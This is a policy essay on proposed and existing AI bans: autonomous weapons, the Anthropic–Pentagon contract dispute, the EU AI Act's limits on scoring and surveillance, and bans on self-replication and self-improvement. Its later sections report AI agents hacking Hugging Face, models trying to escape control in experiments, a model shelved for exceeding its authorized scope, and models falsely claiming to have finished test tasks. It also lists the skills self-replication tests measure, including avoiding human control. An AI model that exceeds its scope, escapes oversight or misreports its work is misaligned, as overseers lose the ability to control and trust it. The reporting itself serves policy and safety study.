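By the Guardian's count, more than 100 states called for new law on autonomous weapons, arguing that the weapons create problems existing law did not foresee. The International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that an autonomous weapon can behave unpredictably, whereas a bullet follows a known path, the Los Angeles Times reported. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Brazil had joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing talks on a treaty. None of the seven is a leading developer of AI weapons, so a ban would restrict them little and restrain stronger armies.

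Ukraine and China fit this pattern less well, since RBC-Ukraine reports that both said they supported or would accept a new protocol. China probably gave up little by taking this position. In earlier papers for the CCW, it described the weapons it wanted to prohibit as ones that, among other things, cannot be stopped once launched and kill indiscriminately, which hardly any army would want. A government can also safely offer to accept a protocol when it expects Russia to block it. Ukraine's position needs a different explanation, because its army already uses partly autonomous drones.

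### What armies gain from autonomy

Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes over for the last 500 meters of the approach, according to Mother Jones (2026). Jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone near the target, and a drone that can finish the attack alone may still hit. Autonomy also reduces the number of soldiers needed to operate drones. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one.

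Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but they say a person will keep deciding what to strike. If so, Ukraine could accept a rule requiring human control and still keep most of what it gains from AI. For example, when a drone steers itself into a tank its pilot has chosen, a person has still selected the target. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones but were not yet in wide use. The military value of full autonomy from search to strike, which a ban would forbid, is therefore partly a guess based on the value of weaker versions.

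Even partial automation has changed the scale of bombing. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's. That is an average of at least one target every 86 seconds over 24 hours. An army working at that pace would need many more analysts, or would have to strike fewer targets, if a person had to examine each one properly first.

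At a meeting in Geneva in September, after about 15 hours of amendments, American and Russian delegates removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. This is better evidence of strategic value than the speeches about innovation and existing law, because two rivals with little else in common objected to the rule that would have slowed them down.

In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones. The figure doesn't separate semi-autonomous drones from the rest, so it doesn't show how many casualties a ban on full autonomy would have prevented. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, warned that individuals and criminals can already buy or build autonomous weapons. That gives powerful states their own reason to want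 a ban, but in Geneva it evidently didn't outweigh the advantage these weapons give them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The money at stake is easier to see in a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). The company wrote its two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, into the contract and built safeguards into the models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). It therefore combined a use-based ban with a behavior-based one.

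Anthropic willingly supplied the military. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had been the first leading AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. DW (2026) reported that he objected to mass domestic surveillance because it was "incompatible with democratic values" and to fully autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough. His objection to autonomous weapons is temporary, since it would weaken as AI became more reliable.

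The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude "for any lawful purpose". In February 2026 it threatened to cancel the contract, and officials spoke of using a Cold War-era law to force the company to comply. The Pentagon offered new wording, but Anthropic said it "made virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). On February 27 Hegseth ordered his department to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it formally did in March. The government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label can stop military contractors from using the company's products in their government work, so it threatened sales far beyond the original contract.

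Hegseth's department quickly made a deal with Anthropic's rival OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) published three red lines of its own: its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. It claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's. But the contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* permits "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law and established safety protocols. For protection, OpenAI relies heavily on running its models only in the cloud, behind its own monitoring software, rather than installing them on devices such as drones.

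OpenAI also maintained that the contract locked in current law on autonomous weapons. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Jeremy Howard and Versweyveld (2026) concluded from the published wording and American contract law that this appears to be wrong. If they are right, a change in the rules could let the Pentagon do more under the same contract. Such a change could come quickly. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo in January had apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. OpenAI won the work with limits tied to the law, and a company that set its own limits lost it.

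Anthropic sued over two designations the government had made under different statutes. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of them, calling it "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The government had argued that Anthropic could manipulate its software. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped the claim that the company could do so after delivery, but the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited occasions when the model had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later fixed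 those problems.

A behavior-based ban would require every developer to do much of what the majority counted against Anthropic. A company that does this alone can lose its customer to a more accommodating rival. If a binding ban had covered every supplier, the Pentagon would have had no such rival to turn to, at least in the United States.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The designation remained in force in early December.

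Anthropic claims in a lawsuit that it lost billions of dollars in missed business and suffered damage to its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). No court has confirmed the figure. If it is even roughly right, two narrow limits cost Anthropic at least ten times the value of the contract that contained them. Anthropic could bear the loss because it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller firm that depended on the Pentagon would have found the same limits much harder to keep.

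The dispute also shows how much the government wanted the freedom it asked for. It was prepared to drop a supplier that its forces relied on, and it used Claude in the war against Iran even after the talks had collapsed. It may have wanted partly to decide for itself, whatever it planned to do. Judge Lin found that it had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, while the appeals court blamed the failed contract negotiations. The Pentagon's complaint has also grown. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has insisted that its only concerns were the two exceptions and that operational decisions belong to the military.

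### Why one ban was easy and the other was not

For the two military bans, the terms of the participation inequality look roughly like this:

| Term | No AI authority over nuclear launch | No fully autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone revenue | None, because nobody sells such a system | Small, because makers could sell drones with a human operator |
| Strategic value | Little for a state whose weapons would survive a first strike | High for an army that faces jamming, lacks pilots or strikes very fast |
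| Compliance cost | Almost none without inspections | Uncertain, but human checks would slow targeting |
| Expected harm avoided | A vast harm, but the ban barely changes its probability | Civilian deaths and spread to criminals, if the main military powers obey |

Strategic value best explains the difference between the two cases. Little revenue is at stake in either, and a ban on autonomous weapons would burden states mainly by making their forces slower, which is itself a military loss. Fear of nuclear war seems a weaker explanation, even though the harm would be far greater, because governments frightened that a rival would automate its launch decision would presumably have asked for more than a one-sentence commitment with no verification.

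Legal force doesn't explain the difference either, since the Lima statement and the military AI blueprint that China declined to endorse in Seoul the same year were both non-binding. Xi accepted human control over nuclear launch, the one decision he had every reason to keep in human hands, but would not endorse general principles for the rest of his forces. The comparison is less clear for the United States, which endorsed the Seoul text under Biden and refused the one in Spain under Trump.

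The American position in Geneva fits the same explanation. The US delegation there mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but it still did not back a binding treaty. These positions are compatible if human control means that a person approves the operation as a whole. A treaty requiring a person to approve each target would have taken away an advantage that the Pentagon was already using in Iran.

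## Social scoring and mass surveillance

The Global Call lists social scoring and mass surveillance among the uses it wants banned, and governments have already adopted texts against both. The broadest text covers 193 states but is not binding. The European Union's AI Act is binding. It covers social scoring, which few companies in Europe were selling, as well as facial recognition and emotion recognition, which have paying customers. Facial recognition also has police support. The Act can therefore be used to test whether governments ban uses that earn little money.

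### One sentence that 193 states adopted

UNESCO's member states agreed in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The sentence defines neither term, so a government that films every street can claim that it is looking for criminals, not conducting mass surveillance. Two campaigners, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), trace the wording in *The AI Red Line Challenge* to a 2019 appeal by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, to prohibit AI that fails to comply with human rights norms.

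UNESCO says its members adopted the text by acclamation on November 23, 2021, so no government had to cast a recorded vote. The text recommends that states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws they think fit. States monitor themselves, while UNESCO offers them methods and collects statistics, and a state that ignores the sentence faces no inspection or penalty.

UNESCO also avoided embarrassing anyone. Gabriela Ramos, who presented the text, called the two practices invasive but named no country or company, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that the 193 members included countries known to use AI for surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time but attended the spring 2021 drafting sessions as an observer, according to UNESCO's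 *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021).

Voluntary status alone can't explain such wide support, since the declaration on military AI in Spain was also voluntary and most governments at that summit did not sign it. UNESCO's members may have found their text easier to accept because the sentence on surveillance is a small part of a long document that also covers schools, jobs, health and the environment, and urges advanced countries to share the benefits of AI with poorer ones. A government that disliked the sentence would have had to delay the whole document to remove it. Adoption is therefore weak evidence that 193 governments were willing to give up mass surveillance, and some of them plainly were not.

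### What the European Union banned

The AI Act of 2024 is much more precise. Its Article 5 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) originally banned eight practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and some kinds of biometric surveillance, which identifies or classifies people by their faces or other physical traits.

The Act's ban on social scoring concerns AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behavior or on known, inferred or predicted personality traits. The ban applies only if the score leads to one of two kinds of bad treatment. The first is treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, such as a city refusing a child a school place because her father dropped litter. The second is treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the conduct, such as a benefits office stopping a family's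 payments for a year over two late forms.

The ban covers companies as well as governments, and Article 5 attaches no exceptions to it. But a recital, an explanatory paragraph preceding the articles, adds that the ban should not affect lawful evaluation of people for a specific purpose (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Banks are the most obvious beneficiaries. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, AI credit scoring that falls outside the ban counts as high-risk, so lenders may continue it under additional duties.

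The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2 of that year. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to its own public authorities, which is important for rules that restrict the police.

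About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement under them. Companies may have dropped the banned practices, or the authorities may not have looked for them. The second is plausible because responsibility is scattered. Ireland's draft law, for example, would divide enforcement among its central bank, workplace relations commission, media regulator and data protection commission. European authorities had also punished some of the same conduct under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which remains the more familiar law.

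Article 5 bans uses, but it also places some burden on developers. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company should not sell a system, including a general-purpose one such as a chatbot, that is "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a banned way. A developer that follows the guidelines has to consider misuse before release, as it would under a behavior-based ban, though they call only for measures proportionate to its role.

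In 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus added two bans to the list, on AI-generated intimate images and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since December 2. The Commission had not proposed them, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported during the talks that several governments and several groups in the European Parliament had asked for more bans of this kind. The first ban takes revenue from companies whose apps undress people in photographs, but no ministry had a use for these apps, and the companies were in a poor position to ask for an exception.

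### Exceptions for the police, narrow definitions for business

Six of the original eight bans concern the scoring, profiling or surveillance of people. The table lists what each one leaves lawful under Article 5, although other laws may still restrict it.

| Practice | What Article 5 bans | What it leaves lawful | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the conduct | Evaluation for a specific lawful purpose | Lenders and others that already score people |
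| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts | Police |
| Face scraping | Untargeted collection of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Targeted collection | Hardly anyone |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work and in education | Medical and safety uses there, and uses everywhere else | Sellers, and police and border agencies |
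| Biometric categorization | Deducing race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from a person's body | Labeling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets, and categorization in law enforcement | AI developers and police |
| Live facial recognition | Real-time identification by the police in public places | Three police purposes, later searches of recordings, and all sales | Police and sellers |

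Few companies in Europe, if any, sold a product that rated citizens' general conduct, and police forces were not asking for one. Some governments used narrower scores. The Dutch system SyRI combined data from several agencies to flag people who might commit welfare fraud, until a court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 on privacy grounds. A score like that might fall under the EU ban if it led to disproportionate treatment, but a fraud office could argue that its purpose was specific and lawful. The ban thus removed hardly any existing revenue or police power, as one would expect of a ban without exceptions if the argument from cost is right.

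The police wanted live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Parliament had supported a full ban in June 2023, but after a three-day negotiation that December, the final law allowed exceptions for the police, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Parliament's retreat is the best evidence that state demand shaped the text, because the governments that had to approve the law also run the police forces that wanted the technology.

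Each government decides whether to permit these exceptions, and national law may be stricter. In Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, an expert expected the rules to differ from country to country, and rights groups complained that the police exceptions weakened people's protection. The rule also applies only to identification in real time. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (2024) examined this limit. Police may not use live facial recognition on a shopping street to catch a shoplifter, but they may run the recording through it the next day, under separate rules.

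Companies that make facial recognition systems kept most of their market for a different reason. Seven of the eight original bans forbid both selling and using a system for the banned practice, but the ban on live facial recognition forbids only use by or for the police. Companies may therefore still sell the equipment in Europe, and a shop that wants to recognize its customers has to comply with the GDPR instead. The ban on emotion recognition is also narrow. It covers only workplaces and schools, so companies may still sell software that guesses the mood of shoppers or of travelers at a border.

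Revenue and state demand therefore shaped Article 5 in different ways. The police mostly received explicit exceptions to bans that would otherwise have covered them, while businesses mostly benefited from definitions too narrow to cover their main products. The text can't show which of these gaps came from lobbying and which from a reasonable judgment that some uses are harmless or helpful. For instance, an exception for systems that warn a hospital of a patient's distress is justified regardless of who asked for it.

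Face scraping fits neither explanation well. The American company Clearview AI built a large business on it, with police forces as customers, yet the ban has no exception for police. The EU may have given up little by adopting the ban when it did. European data protection authorities had already fined Clearview under the GDPR, so the AI Act prohibited a business that was already largely unlawful in Europe, and the company was not European.

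The exceptions for live facial recognition are at least supervised. Before using it, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get authorization from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start first and request authorization within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses they must stop and delete the data. They must also notify regulators of each use, and the regulators report to the Commission every year. Article 5 requires no such reports on social scoring because it bans the practice without exceptions, so a police force that exceeds its authorization will leave more evidence than a company that scores people in secret.

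The Act's widest gap, which affects every practice in the table, is that it does not apply to systems governments use exclusively for national security, defense or the military. According to the Commission's guidelines, the Act still covers a system that also serves ordinary policing. An EU government could therefore use a model solely for intelligence surveillance without breaching Article 5. Only national law, human rights law or a supplier that insisted on limits, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, would restrict that use.

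### Would the bans change anything in China?

China's social credit system is the usual example of what a social scoring ban should prevent. Researchers who have studied it have generally found no single score for each citizen, contrary to the popular picture that many supporters of a ban accept. It consists largely of separate records and blacklists, many of them about companies. The courts maintain the best-known list, which names people who fail to obey a judgment, such as an order to repay a debt, and can bar them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities have tried schemes that give residents points for conduct such as volunteering, and the points mostly earn small benefits. Much of this relies on officials' records and does not need AI.

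China could adopt the European definition as it stands and keep most of what it does. Keeping a debtor off a train might well count as treatment in an unrelated context, but Article 5's ban on social scoring covers only AI systems that evaluate people, and a court's list of debtors is not one. The ban would apply to a city that used AI to add up residents' points and then refused some of them a public service.

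China would have to give up far more under a ban on mass surveillance, because its police use cameras and facial recognition on a very large scale. It was nevertheless a UNESCO member when the organization adopted the sentence against mass surveillance. China could safely accept that sentence because the Recommendation leaves each state to define the practice and judge its own conduct. A binding ban with foreign inspectors would have been a very different decision for China and for democracies whose police use the same technology.

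### Bans in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, in the EU and 19 other places, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They left out the United States and China because, unlike the 20 jurisdictions studied, both are home to developers of the most advanced models. They also left out military and national security rules because governments often keep these secret.

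Five researchers read the original texts of laws, official guidance, strategies and bills between June 8 and July 30, 2026. AI software helped extract provisions from much of the material, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers sorted prohibitions by whether they target a use, a capability or an outcome, meaning a harmful result regardless of design or intent.

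Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. The United Arab Emirates accounts for ten of the 24 capability bans, and many of the Emirati texts are ethics principles or guidance.

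Most of the prohibitions would be hard to enforce. Of the 127, 56% give no indication of who would notice a breach. Over half of the rest rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14% of the rest, about eight prohibitions, name anyone else. None takes effect at a set capability threshold. The strictest bans have the weakest provisions for detection. Of the 39 that allow no exceptions or conditions, 27 include no way of detecting a breach, because they tend to appear in criminal codes and ethics charters that rely on complaints. Conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors, as the rules on live facial recognition do.

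These counts measure how much governments have written, not how well it works. Schwab and colleagues made one record for each section of a text, so a long statute counts for more than a short one, however strict each is. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan account for more than half of the use bans. The researchers also chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, and the study is still a working paper. They warn that the national security rules they left out may contain some bans on the gravest dangers.

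Lost revenue alone doesn't seem to explain why so few of these jurisdictions have banned dangerous capabilities in binding law. They have no frontier developers, so most of the revenue lost to a ban would come from American and Chinese companies. If revenue were the main obstacle, they should be quicker than the United States or China to pass such bans. One reason they haven't may be that a country can't easily regulate a foreign company's model during training. Governments may also fear that a developer would withdraw its models from their market, which would hurt local users and businesses.

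Another explanation, from Schwab and colleagues, is that prohibitions are common where a country already had suitable law, such as criminal law or online safety regulation, and rare where it had none. Bans on sexual images of children and on deceptive deepfakes extend offenses that police and regulators already know how to handle. A legislature can add AI to such a law with a short amendment. The two bans the EU added in December fit this pattern, since making and sharing child sexual abuse images was already a crime there.

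Older law can't be the whole explanation, because most countries have also long had laws against biological weapons and hacking. The team counted a technology-neutral law only if its text named a harm specific to general-purpose AI and covered AI-generated material or conduct. An ordinary ban on making biological weapons would not qualify, even though it applies to someone who uses a chatbot to make them. The count of one prohibition on weapons of mass destruction therefore understates what people are forbidden to do. It better reflects how rarely these governments have told developers what their models must not do, which is the gap that behavior-based bans are meant to fill.

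Governments that have addressed the loss of human control over AI have done so in incompatible terms. Emirati ethics texts forbid AI to hurt or deceive people autonomously. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches. Guidelines in India require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's voluntary code commits developers not to proceed under certain conditions. Schwab and colleagues found no threshold or trigger that any two of these governments share, so diplomats drafting an international ban on uncontrolled AI would have little common wording to start from.

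## Self-replication and self-improvement

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* contains one candidate for the common wording diplomats want on uncontrolled AI. It gives the example of a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Depending on how governments read this phrase, the ban could require something developers already want to do, take many coding agents off the market, or stop AI companies from using their own models for research.

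### What counts as a copy

An AI model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and it runs only when software loads them onto suitable chips. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on testing AI for severe risks, therefore defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete working copy of itself, including weights, application code and software environment, onto other machines without human supervision. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also requires the copies to be able to replicate across the internet.

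A coding agent that hands parts of a job to five other agents usually meets neither definition, because it only sends more requests to the developer's servers without copying the weights. An agent that manages servers comes closer. If a retailer uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to keep its website running, the agent might respond to a rise in traffic by renting another machine and loading a copy of itself there. It would then have made a full replica without human supervision, in a way the retailer welcomes.

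The framework's researchers test a similar situation by asking an agent to balance the load across servers and seeing whether it replicates. In a newer test, they see whether the agent copies itself when threatened by an automated process that keeps shutting down services to save resources. The technical steps can be the same in both cases, so a definition has to consider whether anyone wanted the copy.

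The proposed ban can mean any of the following:

| Reading | What the developer must do | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No unauthorized copying | Prevent its models from copying themselves without permission | No sales, but money and time for security |
| No ability to copy | Release only models that lack the necessary skills | Much of the market for agents that write code and run servers |
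| No significant self-improvement | Keep its models out of much of the work on their successors | Faster research, and its position against rivals that don't comply |

### No copying without permission

No customer pays for a model that copies itself to other servers without permission, and a developer whose weights end up on a stranger's machine has lost its most valuable secret. A ban on unauthorized copying would let the retailer keep its agent, since the retailer had asked for the extra capacity. The World Economic Forum group's version is a little stricter because it forbids AI systems to "autonomously create copies of themselves" and doesn't mention permission, so it might prohibit the retailer's agent too.

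Models also rarely seem to attempt what this rule forbids. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In controlled experiments that AISI cites, though, models sometimes tried to escape human control to reach goals that researchers had set for them. The developer would have to make sure that this never happens outside the laboratory, and in 2026 the leading companies found that this can be disruptive.

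### What containment cost in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that OpenAI paused some training after discovering the attack. The Global Call lists hacking separately from self-replication, but a ban on unauthorized copying would require much the same safeguards, such as closed test environments, constant monitoring and tight limits on what an agent can reach.

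OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on July 20 the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with many new restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. Computing power for this kind of training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Other work resumed under stronger controls, and until August 6 most runs of Astra, the newest class of model, tested the new safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

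The next interruption disrupted training less. On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by another 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the training OpenAI analyzed, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

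OpenAI gives no dollar figure for either interruption. The chip data suggest that the August restrictions mainly delayed work on the company's best model, since researchers soon found other uses for the hardware. This makes a behavioral standard cheaper than the number of paused projects implies, but it also means that a rule aimed at one dangerous model may only shift research to the others.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of August 31, 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

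In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI held the model back because of its behavior, not its skill, and a less skilled model that kept to its instructions would have passed. Lost sales are hard to estimate because many customers presumably kept paying for the older model.

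No treaty required either company to do any of this. They accepted weeks of delay because their own agents had frightened them, or because another attack would have hurt them more than the delay. Each also risked falling behind competitors that kept training, and a ban binding all of them would largely remove that risk.

### No ability to copy

If the ban covers the ability to self-replicate, how much states give up depends on which skills count. AISI identifies four that an agent would need: obtaining its own weights, acquiring money or computing power, installing a working copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines while avoiding human control. AISI tests each skill separately in closed environments, simulating services such as cloud providers where possible.

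According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. The models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power. They were much weaker at installing themselves elsewhere and staying there, and AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in the real world.

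Even the better scores can overstate how reliably models complete the tasks. When AISI first tested seven leading models, the best one scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. But AISI measured the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would score about 52%. The tests may also understate what models can do, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

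Models do best at navigating a cloud provider's website, choosing a machine of the right size and paying for it. Customers want these skills from a coding agent, so capping them would cost more as more companies let agents run their servers.

A cap would disrupt less lawful business if governments limited it to skills with few lawful buyers. In AISI's first round of tests, every model failed to pass a bank-style identity check with false documents. A rule against that ability, or against the ability to hide from the people running the machines, would not affect ordinary cloud work. It would still affect some lawful products, because image generators compete on realism and security firms want agents that can get past defenses.

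The choice of test matters as much as the choice of skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that a real loss of control would require models to combine several abilities over long periods in real environments, which was beyond the systems of the time. A few months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that open-weight models had completed the whole replication process against simple test targets, and that the leading models had done so considerably more often. If simple targets were the legal test, some models that anyone can already download would be illegal, and their developers could not recall them. If the test required success on the open internet against real defenses, a developer could argue that no model had yet replicated under those conditions.

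Researchers can't easily settle this by building a better test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability and applied outside the laboratory. Only two studies dealt with replication. Their results conflicted, so the reviewers called the evidence "speculative", the weakest grade on their scale. That grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

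Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never get fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. The obvious realistic test of replication would be to release a model on the internet and see whether anyone could catch it. A regulator would instead have to rely on tests of separate skills. As AISI explains, a model that fails those tests probably can't replicate, but a model that passes them may or may not be able to. A cautious regulator would ban every model that passes, which would burden the developers of harmless ones.

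The Global Call's organizers cite a forecast, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, in which the experts' median estimate for when AI could replicate and spread on the internet is 2027. If governments began negotiating now, they might finish after that.

### No significant self-improvement

AI developers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which models do the research that produces better models, which then do better research. Developers hope for this loop, which doesn't require a model to edit its own weights, and they worry about it more than about that kind of editing. A ban on this loop would affect work that AI companies do every day.

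Anthropic measures AI's role in its AI research and development on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes AL0 as a person doing everything and AL3 as AI being able to do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use with nobody involved. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

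Anthropic produced these figures from its own records, including staff messages, and it has an interest in looking both advanced and careful. The figures measure who leads the work and are weak evidence of how fast it goes. In its risk report that month, the company judged that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Yet its engineers were producing about eight times as much code, The Decoder reported.

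Those two figures are compatible because writing code is only part of the job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people now struggle to review all the code Claude writes. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If coding takes up a share $p$ of the work and AI makes it $s$ times as fast, the whole speeds up by

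$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If coding were half the work and became eight times as fast, research would go only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast. A ban on AI-written code would therefore slow research less than one might expect from the coding figures, until AI also took over reviewing and planning.

On September 6 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in more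 than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

How much AI OpenAI's researchers use gives a rough idea of what the company would lose. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or more than $138,000 over a year of 230 working days, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it would hardly use so much of its scarce computing power this way if the benefit were small.

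OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that this system could set its own research questions, which the current AI intern can't do. A strict ban on self-improvement would end that project and others like it. If the word "significant" in a ban covered any task that AI leads, Anthropic would have to reorganize about a quarter of its research well before that date.

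The ban would also stop some safety research. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but about 12% of the computing power for research carried out by AI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. Even so, the ban would mostly stop work on making models more capable, which is its purpose.

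### What a human signature would allow

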